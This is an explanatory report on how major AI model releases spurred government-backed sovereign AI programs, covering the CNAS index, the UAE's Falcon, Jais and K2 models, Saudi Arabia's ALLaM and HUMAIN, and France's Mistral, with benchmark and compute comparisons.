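# How frontier model releases spurred national and sovereign AI programs

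## What a sovereign AI program is, and which releases came before the surge

A sovereign AI program is a government-backed effort to build AI computing capacity, models or data at home, so that a country depends less on foreign providers. Governments have started such programs at a growing pace since late 2022, at first mostly in wealthy countries and more recently in places such as Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea. Some have paid for supercomputers, while others have funded models for their own languages or the text collections needed to train them.

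The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a public index of sovereign AI projects. According to the index's main page, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the United States and China hold 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running the most advanced AI, and companies in those two countries have built nearly all of the top-ranked models. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, puts the American share of computing power at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15. Governments elsewhere say they want their own AI capacity in order to protect sensitive data, equip their armed forces, attract investment and see their languages and norms reflected in AI systems. Some also fear relying too heavily on either power. A single program often has several of these motives.

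### Some terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is, because newer models are far more capable.

Most of the models that matter here are large language models. Each contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train the model, a developer has it repeatedly predict the next token in a text (roughly a word or part of one) and adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. The first models in Meta's LLaMA family had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability because the amount and quality of the training text also matter. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA did better on most tests than OpenAI's older GPT-3, which had 175 billion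 parameters but was trained on less than a third as much text.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation this process requires. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained the largest model in *LLaMA* on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 2,048 GPUs (the specialized chips that do most AI computing) for about 21 days. That is roughly a million hours on a single chip, not counting any trial runs, for a model that is small by current standards.

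A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, subject to its license. A government that uses a closed model depends on a provider that can raise the price, change the product or end the service, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off a copy already running in a ministry's own data center.

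Training a model from scratch means starting with random parameters instead of another model's. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Leading developers routinely fine-tune too, and OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model it already had. A country might fine-tune a foreign open-weight model on its own laws, newspapers and school textbooks, and CNAS finds that most governments with model projects do something similar. Some projects first train the base model further on raw text, which costs more than fine-tuning alone. CNAS still classes these as adaptations, and uses "trained from scratch" only for projects that train new base weights.

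### What counts as a sovereign AI project

Sovereign AI has no agreed definition. CSET points out that companies, governments and international bodies all use the term differently, and that in practice countries control some parts of their AI systems while renting or importing the rest. CNAS uses criteria that a researcher can check, and its index includes a project only if it has material public support, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and a substantive investment in AI infrastructure, models or data.

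CNAS's methodology document, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), defines each condition. Public support requires both a formal instrument, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and an actual contribution, such as money, land, tax credits or computing time. A minister's endorsement or a press release about a "strategic partnership" is not enough. The strategic link must be explicit and concern national security, the economy, or the preservation of culture and language. The public contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. If a government publishes no budget, CNAS looks for a documented channel for public resources to reach the project, and for signs of scale such as the hardware or the size of the model.

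Several things fall outside the index as a result:

- regulation without any investment in technology;
- private ventures that advertise "sovereignty" but have no government backing;
- ordinary purchases of commercial AI, such as chatbot subscriptions for civil servants;
- everything in the United States and China, because CNAS wanted to track the rest of the world.

"Sovereign" here describes a government's aim, so a project can qualify even if foreign companies supply all its chips. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. NVIDIA, the American chip designer, supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

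CNAS sorts the projects into three layers. The infrastructure layer covers AI data centers, supercomputers such as Germany's JUPITER, and schemes that give domestic users access to computing time. The model layer covers efforts to develop or adapt AI models, such as Chile's Latam-GPT. The data layer covers national training datasets and platforms for sharing them, such as India's AIKosha.

The index contained one project in January 2023 and 184, in 67 countries, by the end of June 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Governments added 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, each more than in all of 2024. Infrastructure accounts for 59 percent of the projects, models for 32 percent and data for 9 percent. These shares are probably approximate, because they add up to exactly 100 even though CNAS states that it counts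 a project spanning two layers in both. Infrastructure's share is rising, and it made up 80 percent of the projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026.

These figures measure how widely the idea has spread, but they are a poor measure of effort because every project counts once, whatever its size. The University of Cape Town's computing initiative, with a reported grant of about $4.2 million, counts the same as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud. Forty percent of the countries in the index back only one project, while the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of the investment that governments have disclosed. Some entries are still only announcements backed by a formal commitment, and those projects may never be built. A shared European program can also produce several entries, because CNAS lists the regional program once and then separately lists each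 country that hosts a distinct facility.

CNAS counts only projects that began or received new AI investment on or after December 1, 2022, a date it chose to capture the spending it believes ChatGPT set off. The count will therefore be close to zero in January 2023 regardless of what governments had been doing before, which limits its use as evidence about causes.

Broader definitions give a different picture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about AI, and adds applications and skilled workers to the three layers that CNAS uses. Its data on publicly backed AI supercomputers also go back further. Europe and Central Asia had 3 such machines in 2018 and 44 by 2025. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, reject a yes-or-no test altogether. The two researchers, who work at the consulting firm Accenture,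 propose a score between 0 and 1:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

Here D, C, M and N stand for a country's control over data, computing, models and norms, and the weights w, which add up to 1, reflect what its government cares about most. In this framework, control over data and control over computing reinforce each other in increasing control over models, so money spent on models alone achieves less where either is weak. The approach captures partial control better than CNAS's test, but it is much harder to apply to 67 countries and can't be used to count programs.

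### The releases

The first of these releases was ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI put online on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview." OpenAI had built it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year, so the underlying technology was not new (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI did not publish the weights. The release showed how many people would use such a system once they could talk to it. OpenAI's employees had bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Willison (2023) records on his technology weblog that the company's president announced a million within five days.

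Meta took a more open approach with LLaMA, released on February 24, 2023. Touvron and colleagues had trained the models entirely on publicly available data, and the 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single GPU. This suggested that developers could build a capable model without secret data, and that users could run one without a large data center. But SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the license allowed only research use and that Meta would decide on access case by case, with academics and people affiliated with governments among those eligible. Meta later released Llama 2.

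OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it showed how quickly capability was rising. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that it scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent. Another result matters more for countries that worry about their languages. OpenAI translated a standard test of general knowledge into 26 languages, and in 24 of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 did better than the best earlier models had done in English. OpenAI kept the weights closed and, citing competition and safety, also withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and training compute, so outsiders could not learn how to build a similar model from the release.

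DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did the opposite in January 2025 with R1. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before it gives an answer. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company trained it. The researchers began with a base model they already had, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, coding and logic. They supplied no worked solutions. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts, and simple rules scored each one for a correct final answer and for the right format. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

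advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Each step made attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Over 10,400 steps, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent.

That experimental version, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at helpfulness and safety. It then posted the weights on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, along with several smaller models to which it had transferred some of R1's reasoning ability. Developers elsewhere could use the model, the method or both. But the method started from a strong base model, so a country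 without one would have had to use someone else's.

Anthropic, another American company, restricted access the most. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, all American, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic set out to add about 150 more in early June.

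A public version followed within days. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) dates the launch of Claude Fable 5 to June 9. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, but Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. An older, weaker model answers instead when a request concerns hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, or when the classifiers detect signs of distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic did not release the weights of either model, and *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed. Later in June, a US order cut off foreign access to both models. Anthropic has since restored access, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, costs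 structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split between a public Fable 5.1 and a restricted Mythos 5.1 on September 1.

### How a release could prompt a program

A foreign release could lead a government to start a program in at least three ways. The examples below are invented.

The demonstration route works by showing officials what the technology can do. Suppose the prime minister of a small island state watches an aide use a new foreign chatbot to draft a trade brief in ten minutes. The government, which has never had an AI budget, creates one by spring. It would have done so whether the chatbot came from an ally or a rival.

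In the dependence route, a release leads a government to fund its own AI because it fears being cut off from foreign models. For example, a tax office might use a foreign model for its correspondence for two years without complaint. The developer then releases a much better version, but only to customers in the developer's home country. The tax office's model still works, but the finance ministry asks what would happen if it stopped, and parliament funds a domestic data center.

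The enablement route makes it cheaper to start a program. For example, a science ministry might reject a university's requests for years to build a model in the national language because it would cost too much. Then a foreign company publishes the weights of a good model, the university proposes fine-tuning it for $400,000, and the ministry agrees.

The routes depend on different features of a release. Demonstration requires only that officials notice a new capability, so a closed model works as well as an open one. Dependence may not require a new capability, since a change in who is allowed to use an existing model could be enough. Enablement requires something others can reuse, which R1 provided in full and GPT-4 hardly at all.

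An open-weight release makes a national model cheaper to build, but it also weakens one of the arguments for building it, because a government that holds its own copy of a foreign model has less reason to fear losing access. However, the government is only assured of access to the version it has already downloaded, since the developer may keep the next one closed.

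## Falcon, Jais and HUMAIN in the Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched a national AI strategy in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and appointed a minister for AI the same month. The strategy's aims were mostly economic and administrative: better government services, a valuable new market, and first place in the world for AI investment. Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, then created the institutions that later built models. It announced the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university, in 2019, and set up the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research center, in 2020.

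In April 2022, TII announced Noor, a large language model for Arabic with 10 billion parameters, which it built with the help of the French company LightOn. The UAE therefore had a budget, a staff and a working model before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT can't have started the Emirati program, although it may have made it larger.

### Falcon and Jais

TII's next models, the Falcon family, were much bigger and mainly English. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) report in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* that work on the training software began in August 2022 and training began in December 2022. ChatGPT came out between those dates, so TII had committed engineers to the project before it could have seen the public's reaction to ChatGPT.

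The largest version, Falcon-180B, has 180 billion parameters. TII trained it from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages filtered for quality and deduplicated. It used up to 4,096 NVIDIA A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, so the UAE relied on rented American hardware for its most ambitious model of 2023. TII published the weights of all three sizes. The 7-billion and 40-billion-parameter versions carry the Apache 2.0 license, which allows almost any use, including commercial, while Falcon-180B has a license with conditions on responsible use.

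Almazrouei and colleagues ranked Falcon-180B among the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. Their best evidence is a set of standard language tasks on which it reached 99.5 percent of PaLM 2 Large's average score. The comparison with OpenAI's models is less flattering:

| Test | Falcon-180B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6 | 70.0 | 86.5 |
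| HellaSwag (common sense) | 89.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 35.4 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

Falcon-180B was roughly level with GPT-3.5 on general knowledge, behind it on coding, and well behind GPT-4 on all three tests. It was still a strong result for a three-year-old laboratory, and anyone could download the model. TII has since concentrated on smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters.

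Jais, released in August 2023, was instead designed to work well in Arabic, which has more than 400 million speakers but relatively little good text online. Its developers were MBZUAI, the American chip company Cerebras, and Inception, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) report in *Jais and Jais-chat* that they collected 55 billion tokens of Arabic. To make up for the shortage, they added 18 billion by machine-translating English Wikipedia and English books, and repeated the Arabic text 1.6 times during training. They also mixed in twice as much English, plus some computer code, for a total of 395 billion tokens. They included the English to teach the model knowledge and reasoning that it could use in Arabic.

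The first Jais had 13 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023. The team trained it from scratch and released it under Apache 2.0. Sahu and colleagues compared it with open models and found that it beat all of them in Arabic by a wide margin and was competitive in English with those of similar size. About two-fifths of the original Arabic text in its training data came from a collection that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had assembled, partly from older international datasets.

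### K2 Think and its Chinese base model

MBZUAI opened a laboratory, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), in May 2025. Four months later, MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. It is based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, describe what the Emirati team added:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen on a public collection of worked examples that show long chains of reasoning.
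2. They applied reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers, using the same algorithm that DeepSeek had used for R1.
3. When a user asks a question, a second model first writes a short plan. K2 Think then produces three answers, and another model compares them in pairs to choose the best.
4. Cerebras hardware runs the system at about 2,000 tokens per second, roughly ten times the usual speed.

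The whole K2 Think system averaged 68.0 percent on four sets of competition mathematics problems. That was higher than OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B (67.2) and DeepSeek V3.1 (64.4), which are both several times larger, but lower than GPT-5 (80.2). K2 Think was weaker outside mathematics, scoring 10.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, compared with 28.6 for GPT-5.

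The comparison with the open models favors K2 Think, because it had a planner and the best of three attempts while the other models had neither. Cheng and colleagues also report scores for the trained model alone, which average 63.6 percent when weighted by the number of questions in each set. That is below both GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. The training clearly improved on Qwen, but the lead over larger models came from the planner and the selection among three attempts.

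K2 Think is a clear case of the enablement route. Alibaba supplied the weights and DeepSeek had published the method, so a small team could do the rest. MBZUAI had already downloaded the weights and had little reason to fear a sudden cutoff, but it did not choose what Qwen learned and can't inspect Alibaba's training data. It also can't count on the next version having open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a 2026 essay by Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the CNAS index, notes that Alibaba has signaled a more closed approach.

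The launch publicity said little about K2 Think's Qwen base. The press release, which the Australian news agency AAP carried as *MBZUAI and G42 Launch K2 Think*, called the system fully open source, "from training data and parameter weights" to the deployment software. That was true of what MBZUAI had added, but Qwen's own training data was not open. MBZUAI effectively conceded this four months later by replacing Qwen as the base model.

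### A domestic base model

The replacement was K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that IFM trained from scratch and released in December 2025. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that it outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, an older Alibaba model of about the same size, and came close to a newer, much larger one. In January 2026 IFM used it to build K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) presents as the institute's first "fully sovereign" reasoning model. That label slightly overstates the model's independence, since the training problems included science questions from an NVIDIA dataset. Still, MBZUAI now had its own base model and no longer needed Alibaba's weights.

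IFM went much further with K2 Horizon, a family of six models that it launched on September 3, 2026. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters. It sends each token through only a few of its parts, so it uses about 23 billion parameters per token. The K2 Team's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), says that IFM trained it from scratch on 15.1 trillion tokens, using NVIDIA H200 chips.

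The report's unusually frank record of the training run is evidence that IFM built its own model rather than putting a national label on someone else's. The model's error rate on its training text sometimes jumped without warning, and on 40 occasions the engineers had to resume from an earlier saved copy. During one difficult stretch, they restarted from the same copy more than forty times before training got past the problem. IFM released the weights, the code, the logs and most of the training data, and licensed the models under Apache 2.0.

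IFM trained K2 Horizon from scratch, but some of what the model learned came from American and Chinese models. The K2 Team says that about 10 trillion tokens of its pre-training data are synthetic (generated by software). Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B generated much of this text, including more than a trillion tokens of worked mathematics. The team did not check most of these solutions, reasoning that one with a wrong final answer may still contain thousands of tokens of useful steps.

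IFM compares the largest version with other models on its download page, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*. A few of the results are below. GLM 5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model with twice as many parameters, and Claude Sonnet 5 is a closed model from Anthropic.

| Test | K2 Horizon | GLM 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working in a command line) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
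| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 32.0 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 16.9 |

K2 Horizon is a good open model but not a frontier model. It does well at routine work with tools and much worse at difficult science. The page leaves out Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, so it doesn't show how far K2 Horizon is from the frontier. *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, from the outside testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the model 31 points on the company's general index, against a median of 18 for open-weight models of similar size.

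Its training compute helps explain why. A common rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. For the main Emirati models trained from scratch, the rule gives:

| Model | Year | N (billions) | D (trillions) | Compute (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B | 2023 | 13 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
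| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 2026 | 32 | 21.9 | 4.2 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 2026 | 24 | 15.1 | 2.1 |

These estimates leave out the later stages of training, which would add perhaps a tenth to the K2 Horizon figures. Even so, IFM's largest model of 2026 took less computing power to train than TII's largest of 2023. Almazrouei and colleagues cite an unconfirmed estimate that GPT-4 took four or five times as much as Falcon-180B. If that is right, no model in the table comes near the amount OpenAI was already using for a single model by early 2023. Better data and methods now give Emirati developers far more capability per operation, but they have not joined other developers in training with ever more computing power.

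The Jais project has both trained models from scratch and adapted existing ones. After the first models, the developers adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Arabic, then returned to training from scratch for *Jais 2* (2026), which comes in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. The newest generation adapts K2 Horizon, an Emirati model. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that further training raised K2 Horizon's average score in Arabic by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model's size, and that the largest version is competitive with Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic. Good Arabic text is still scarce. Natural Arabic web pages and literature made up only about 19 percent of the first stage of this training, and translated and synthetic Arabic about 38 percent. Building an Arabic model on an Emirati base is new, and it is probably the most practical benefit the UAE has gained from training its own models.

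### State owners and American chips

The organizations behind these models all have ties to the Abu Dhabi government or its ruling family. TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body, and works much like a national laboratory. MBZUAI is a university that the government founded and funds. G42 is a company founded in 2018 whose state and private shareholders include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi created in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. MGX buys stakes in AI infrastructure and companies abroad, including OpenAI and xAI.

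This arrangement lets a few officials use research, business and foreign policy for the same ends. It also made G42's choice of business partners a diplomatic matter. G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and its investment fund held shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. American officials worried that advanced chips or know-how might reach China through Abu Dhabi. G42 could not ignore these concerns, because since 2023 the United States had required licenses for exports of the best AI chips to the Gulf.

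G42 chose to work with the United States rather than China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later G42 said it had disposed of its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and the two companies signed a security agreement worked out with the U.S. and UAE governments.

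The larger reward came in May 2025, when the US and UAE governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Its planned capacity was five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The UAE agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to guard against diversion of American technology, and to finance data centers in the United States at least as powerful as those in the UAE. A week later, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA and other companies announced the first part of the campus, a one-gigawatt computing center called Stargate UAE. G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

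K2 Think came out less than four months after the Stargate UAE announcement, and Chavez points out the awkward timing. The UAE had just tied its computing to American suppliers, yet one of its flagship models was built on Qwen, a Chinese model. This didn't breach the American conditions, which dealt mainly with hardware, investment and security, and Qwen was free for anyone to download. A country can therefore align with one power on chips and borrow models from the other, at least as long as both keep supplying them.

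Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud involves the same trade-off. CNAS lists more than 4,000 NVIDIA chips in the system, which Oracle operates in facilities provided by G42's subsidiary Core42. The system is designed to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate, but it offers Abu Dhabi much less protection if Washington blocks the supply or servicing of the machines.

### Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and HUMAIN

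Saudi Arabia also had AI plans before ChatGPT. It created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) in 2019, and in October 2020 published a strategy that aimed to attract about $20 billion in data and AI investment and train 20,000 specialists by 2030. As in the UAE, the stated goals were growth and a place among the leading countries. They fitted Vision 2030, the kingdom's program to reduce its dependence on oil.

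Its main language model, ALLaM, came later than Falcon and Jais. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay et al., 2024) describes how SDAIA's researchers adapted a model trained mainly on English to Arabic. They first added Arabic entries to the model's vocabulary so that Arabic words would be split into fewer fragments. They then continued its training on a mixture of Arabic and English, including translated texts to link the two languages. The English text helped preserve what the model had learned earlier. Bari and colleagues report the best results of the time on several Arabic tests, but these results do not show that ALLaM came close to GPT-4 in general ability.

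*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some versions of ALLaM started from Meta's Llama 2, while SDAIA trained others from scratch. The training data contained more than 3 trillion tokens in the two languages, and 160 government organizations and over 400 experts helped assemble it. The government organizations' contribution may be ALLaM's most distinctive feature, because a foreign company can hire Arabic speakers but can't easily get 160 Saudi agencies to share their documents. SDAIA has released a 7-billion-parameter version under Apache 2.0.

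Saudi Arabia reorganized its AI effort on May 12, 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched HUMAIN, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. The crown prince chairs HUMAIN, whose business covers data centers, cloud services, models and applications. The company took over development of the ALLaM language model, and in August 2025 it launched HUMAIN Chat, an Arabic chatbot built on a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM.

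HUMAIN's hardware plans were much larger. During President Trump's visit to Riyadh, which began the day after the launch, the company announced a first order of 18,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips and a joint investment of up to $10 billion with AMD, another American chip designer. By November the plan had grown to as many as 600,000 NVIDIA chips over three years, along with a 500-megawatt data center for Elon Musk's company xAI. That month the Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN up to 35,000 GB300s, the same number as G42 and about 6 percent of the 600,000.

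HUMAIN's position in late 2026 is clearer in computing than in models. It has American partners, approval to import advanced chips and at least one large foreign customer, although the headline numbers are targets and limits that give little indication of how many chips are running. As a model developer, it has published far less than MBZUAI. *Jais 3*, which reviewed Arabic models in November 2026, still relied on the 2024 paper for its account of ALLaM.

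### Investments or serious attempts to build models

One view is that the Gulf programs are mainly investments and tools of diplomacy. Much of the evidence is financial. According to CNAS, the UAE and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government spending on sovereign AI, although the totals mix announced plans with money already spent. The largest Gulf projects are data centers, which can earn rent from foreign AI companies whether or not any Emirati or Saudi model succeeds. The biggest deals were also part of a presidential visit. On this view, the models are useful publicity, while the governments' real goals are income after oil and secure American protection.

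The other view is that the Gulf states are making a serious attempt to build AI. Noor and Falcon's training software both predate the ChatGPT boom, and TII trained Falcon-180B long before the large chip agreements. MBZUAI replaced a borrowed base model with its own within four months, then published enough detail for others to repeat the work. Selling computing time required none of this. But CNAS wrote in August 2026 that all the sovereign models trained from scratch lagged far behind the frontier, and K2 Horizon, released two weeks later, narrowed the gap without closing it.

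Official statements don't settle the question of motive. In the strategies of 2017 and 2020, officials wrote about investment, services and skills, while in recent years they have talked more about independence. MBZUAI (2026) called K2 Think V2 a milestone for the country's "technological sovereignty," and at the launch of K2 Horizon the university's president, Eric Xing, described the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it," according to MBZUAI (2026). Both were promoting a product. The economic motive is older, and nothing suggests it has gone away.

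Some Gulf institutions develop models, while others mainly invest or build infrastructure. TII and MBZUAI are model developers, and MBZUAI is now the stronger of the two. MGX is an investor, and G42 mostly builds infrastructure but also supports research. In Saudi Arabia the emphasis is more on investment, since HUMAIN has announced very large spending on chips but has published little work on models.

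A better test will be what the Gulf states do with their new chips. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 35,000 GB300s could repeat all of Falcon-180B's training in less than two days, so a shortage of hardware would no longer explain why Emirati and Saudi models are so much smaller than the leading ones. If G42 and HUMAIN rent nearly all of that capacity to American companies, the first view will look right. A training run ten or twenty times the size of Falcon's would be strong evidence for the second view.

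## Mistral as France's national champion

Like the Gulf states, France had an AI policy well before ChatGPT. President Emmanuel Macron announced a national strategy in March 2018 and promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022. The strategy followed a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, who argued that France and Europe had to stay independent of the American and Chinese giants. Some of the money went into Jean Zay, a public supercomputer outside Paris that the national research agency, CNRS, has run since 2019. Researchers who agree to publish their results can use it for free.

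Jean Zay made BLOOM possible. BigScience, a volunteer project of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, built the model. They trained it from scratch on 384 NVIDIA chips for nearly four months in 2022, using computing time worth about €3 million. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, and learned from 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, its training took about a tenth as much compute as Falcon-180B's.

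BigScience published BLOOM's weights in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. In English, BLOOM was generally weaker than GPT-3, which was already two years old. But it showed that a public supercomputer in France could train a very large model, and the project gave a group of young engineers rare experience in training one. At least three of them later worked on Mistral's first model.

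### Three researchers leave Google and Meta

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. Mensch came from Google DeepMind. Lample and Lacroix came from Meta, where they had helped write the LLaMA paper, so they already knew how to build a language model.

In *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, the *Fortune* reporter Nolan (2026) finds that Mistral's three founders all describe a similar wish to "open up" the kind of technology they had been building behind closed doors for American laboratories. Their 2023 pitch to investors also presented the lack of a serious European competitor as a geopolitical problem.

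Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on standard tests with about half the parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, released that December, was a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion parameters that used only about 13 billion for each token. It matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most of the tests Mistral reported. About a year after ChatGPT's release, anyone could download a model roughly as capable, which a small company had built in eight months. Developers in several other countries have since used Mistral's models as a base for their own.

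The company was less open with its best models once it had customers:

| Model | Release | Parameters (billions) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 | Open weights, but commercial use needs a paid license |
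| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 | Open weights, modified MIT license |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1,000 | Open weights, with limits on hosting companies |

For almost two years, Mistral gave away smaller models and charged for the strongest one. It probably returned to open flagships partly because Chinese competitors were giving away better models than the ones it was selling. Openness also became a selling point after the June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said customers in regulated industries now ask above all for "business continuity."

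The Large 4 license still protects Mistral's own business. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Mistral Large 4*, a company can run the model internally or build it into a product without asking permission. But a company that sells customers direct access to hosted models needs a separate license from Mistral for any commercial use. Moonshot AI has a similar rule for Kimi K3, but it applies only to companies with more than $20 million in revenue. Mistral's rule has no revenue minimum, so it also affects small European cloud providers, which a policy of European independence might be expected to help.

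### How good Large 4 is

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA GPUs in its own European data centers. That is about a ninth as many chips as the United States has authorized G42 to buy. The training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union.

On the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Large 4 stood as follows at the end of October 2026:

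| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Closed | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Open | 26 |

Large 4 is therefore a long way from the frontier and somewhat behind the best Chinese open models. It does better in programming. Mistral reports a score of 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 40 for GLM-5.3 and 60.9 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.1. Its lead over other open models was likely to be short, because Moonshot had announced that within a week it would release a model scoring 67 percent. Stock called Large 4 the best open model for cybersecurity, but in Mistral's own chart of a general cybersecurity index, two Chinese open models score 56 and 57 percent to its 51.

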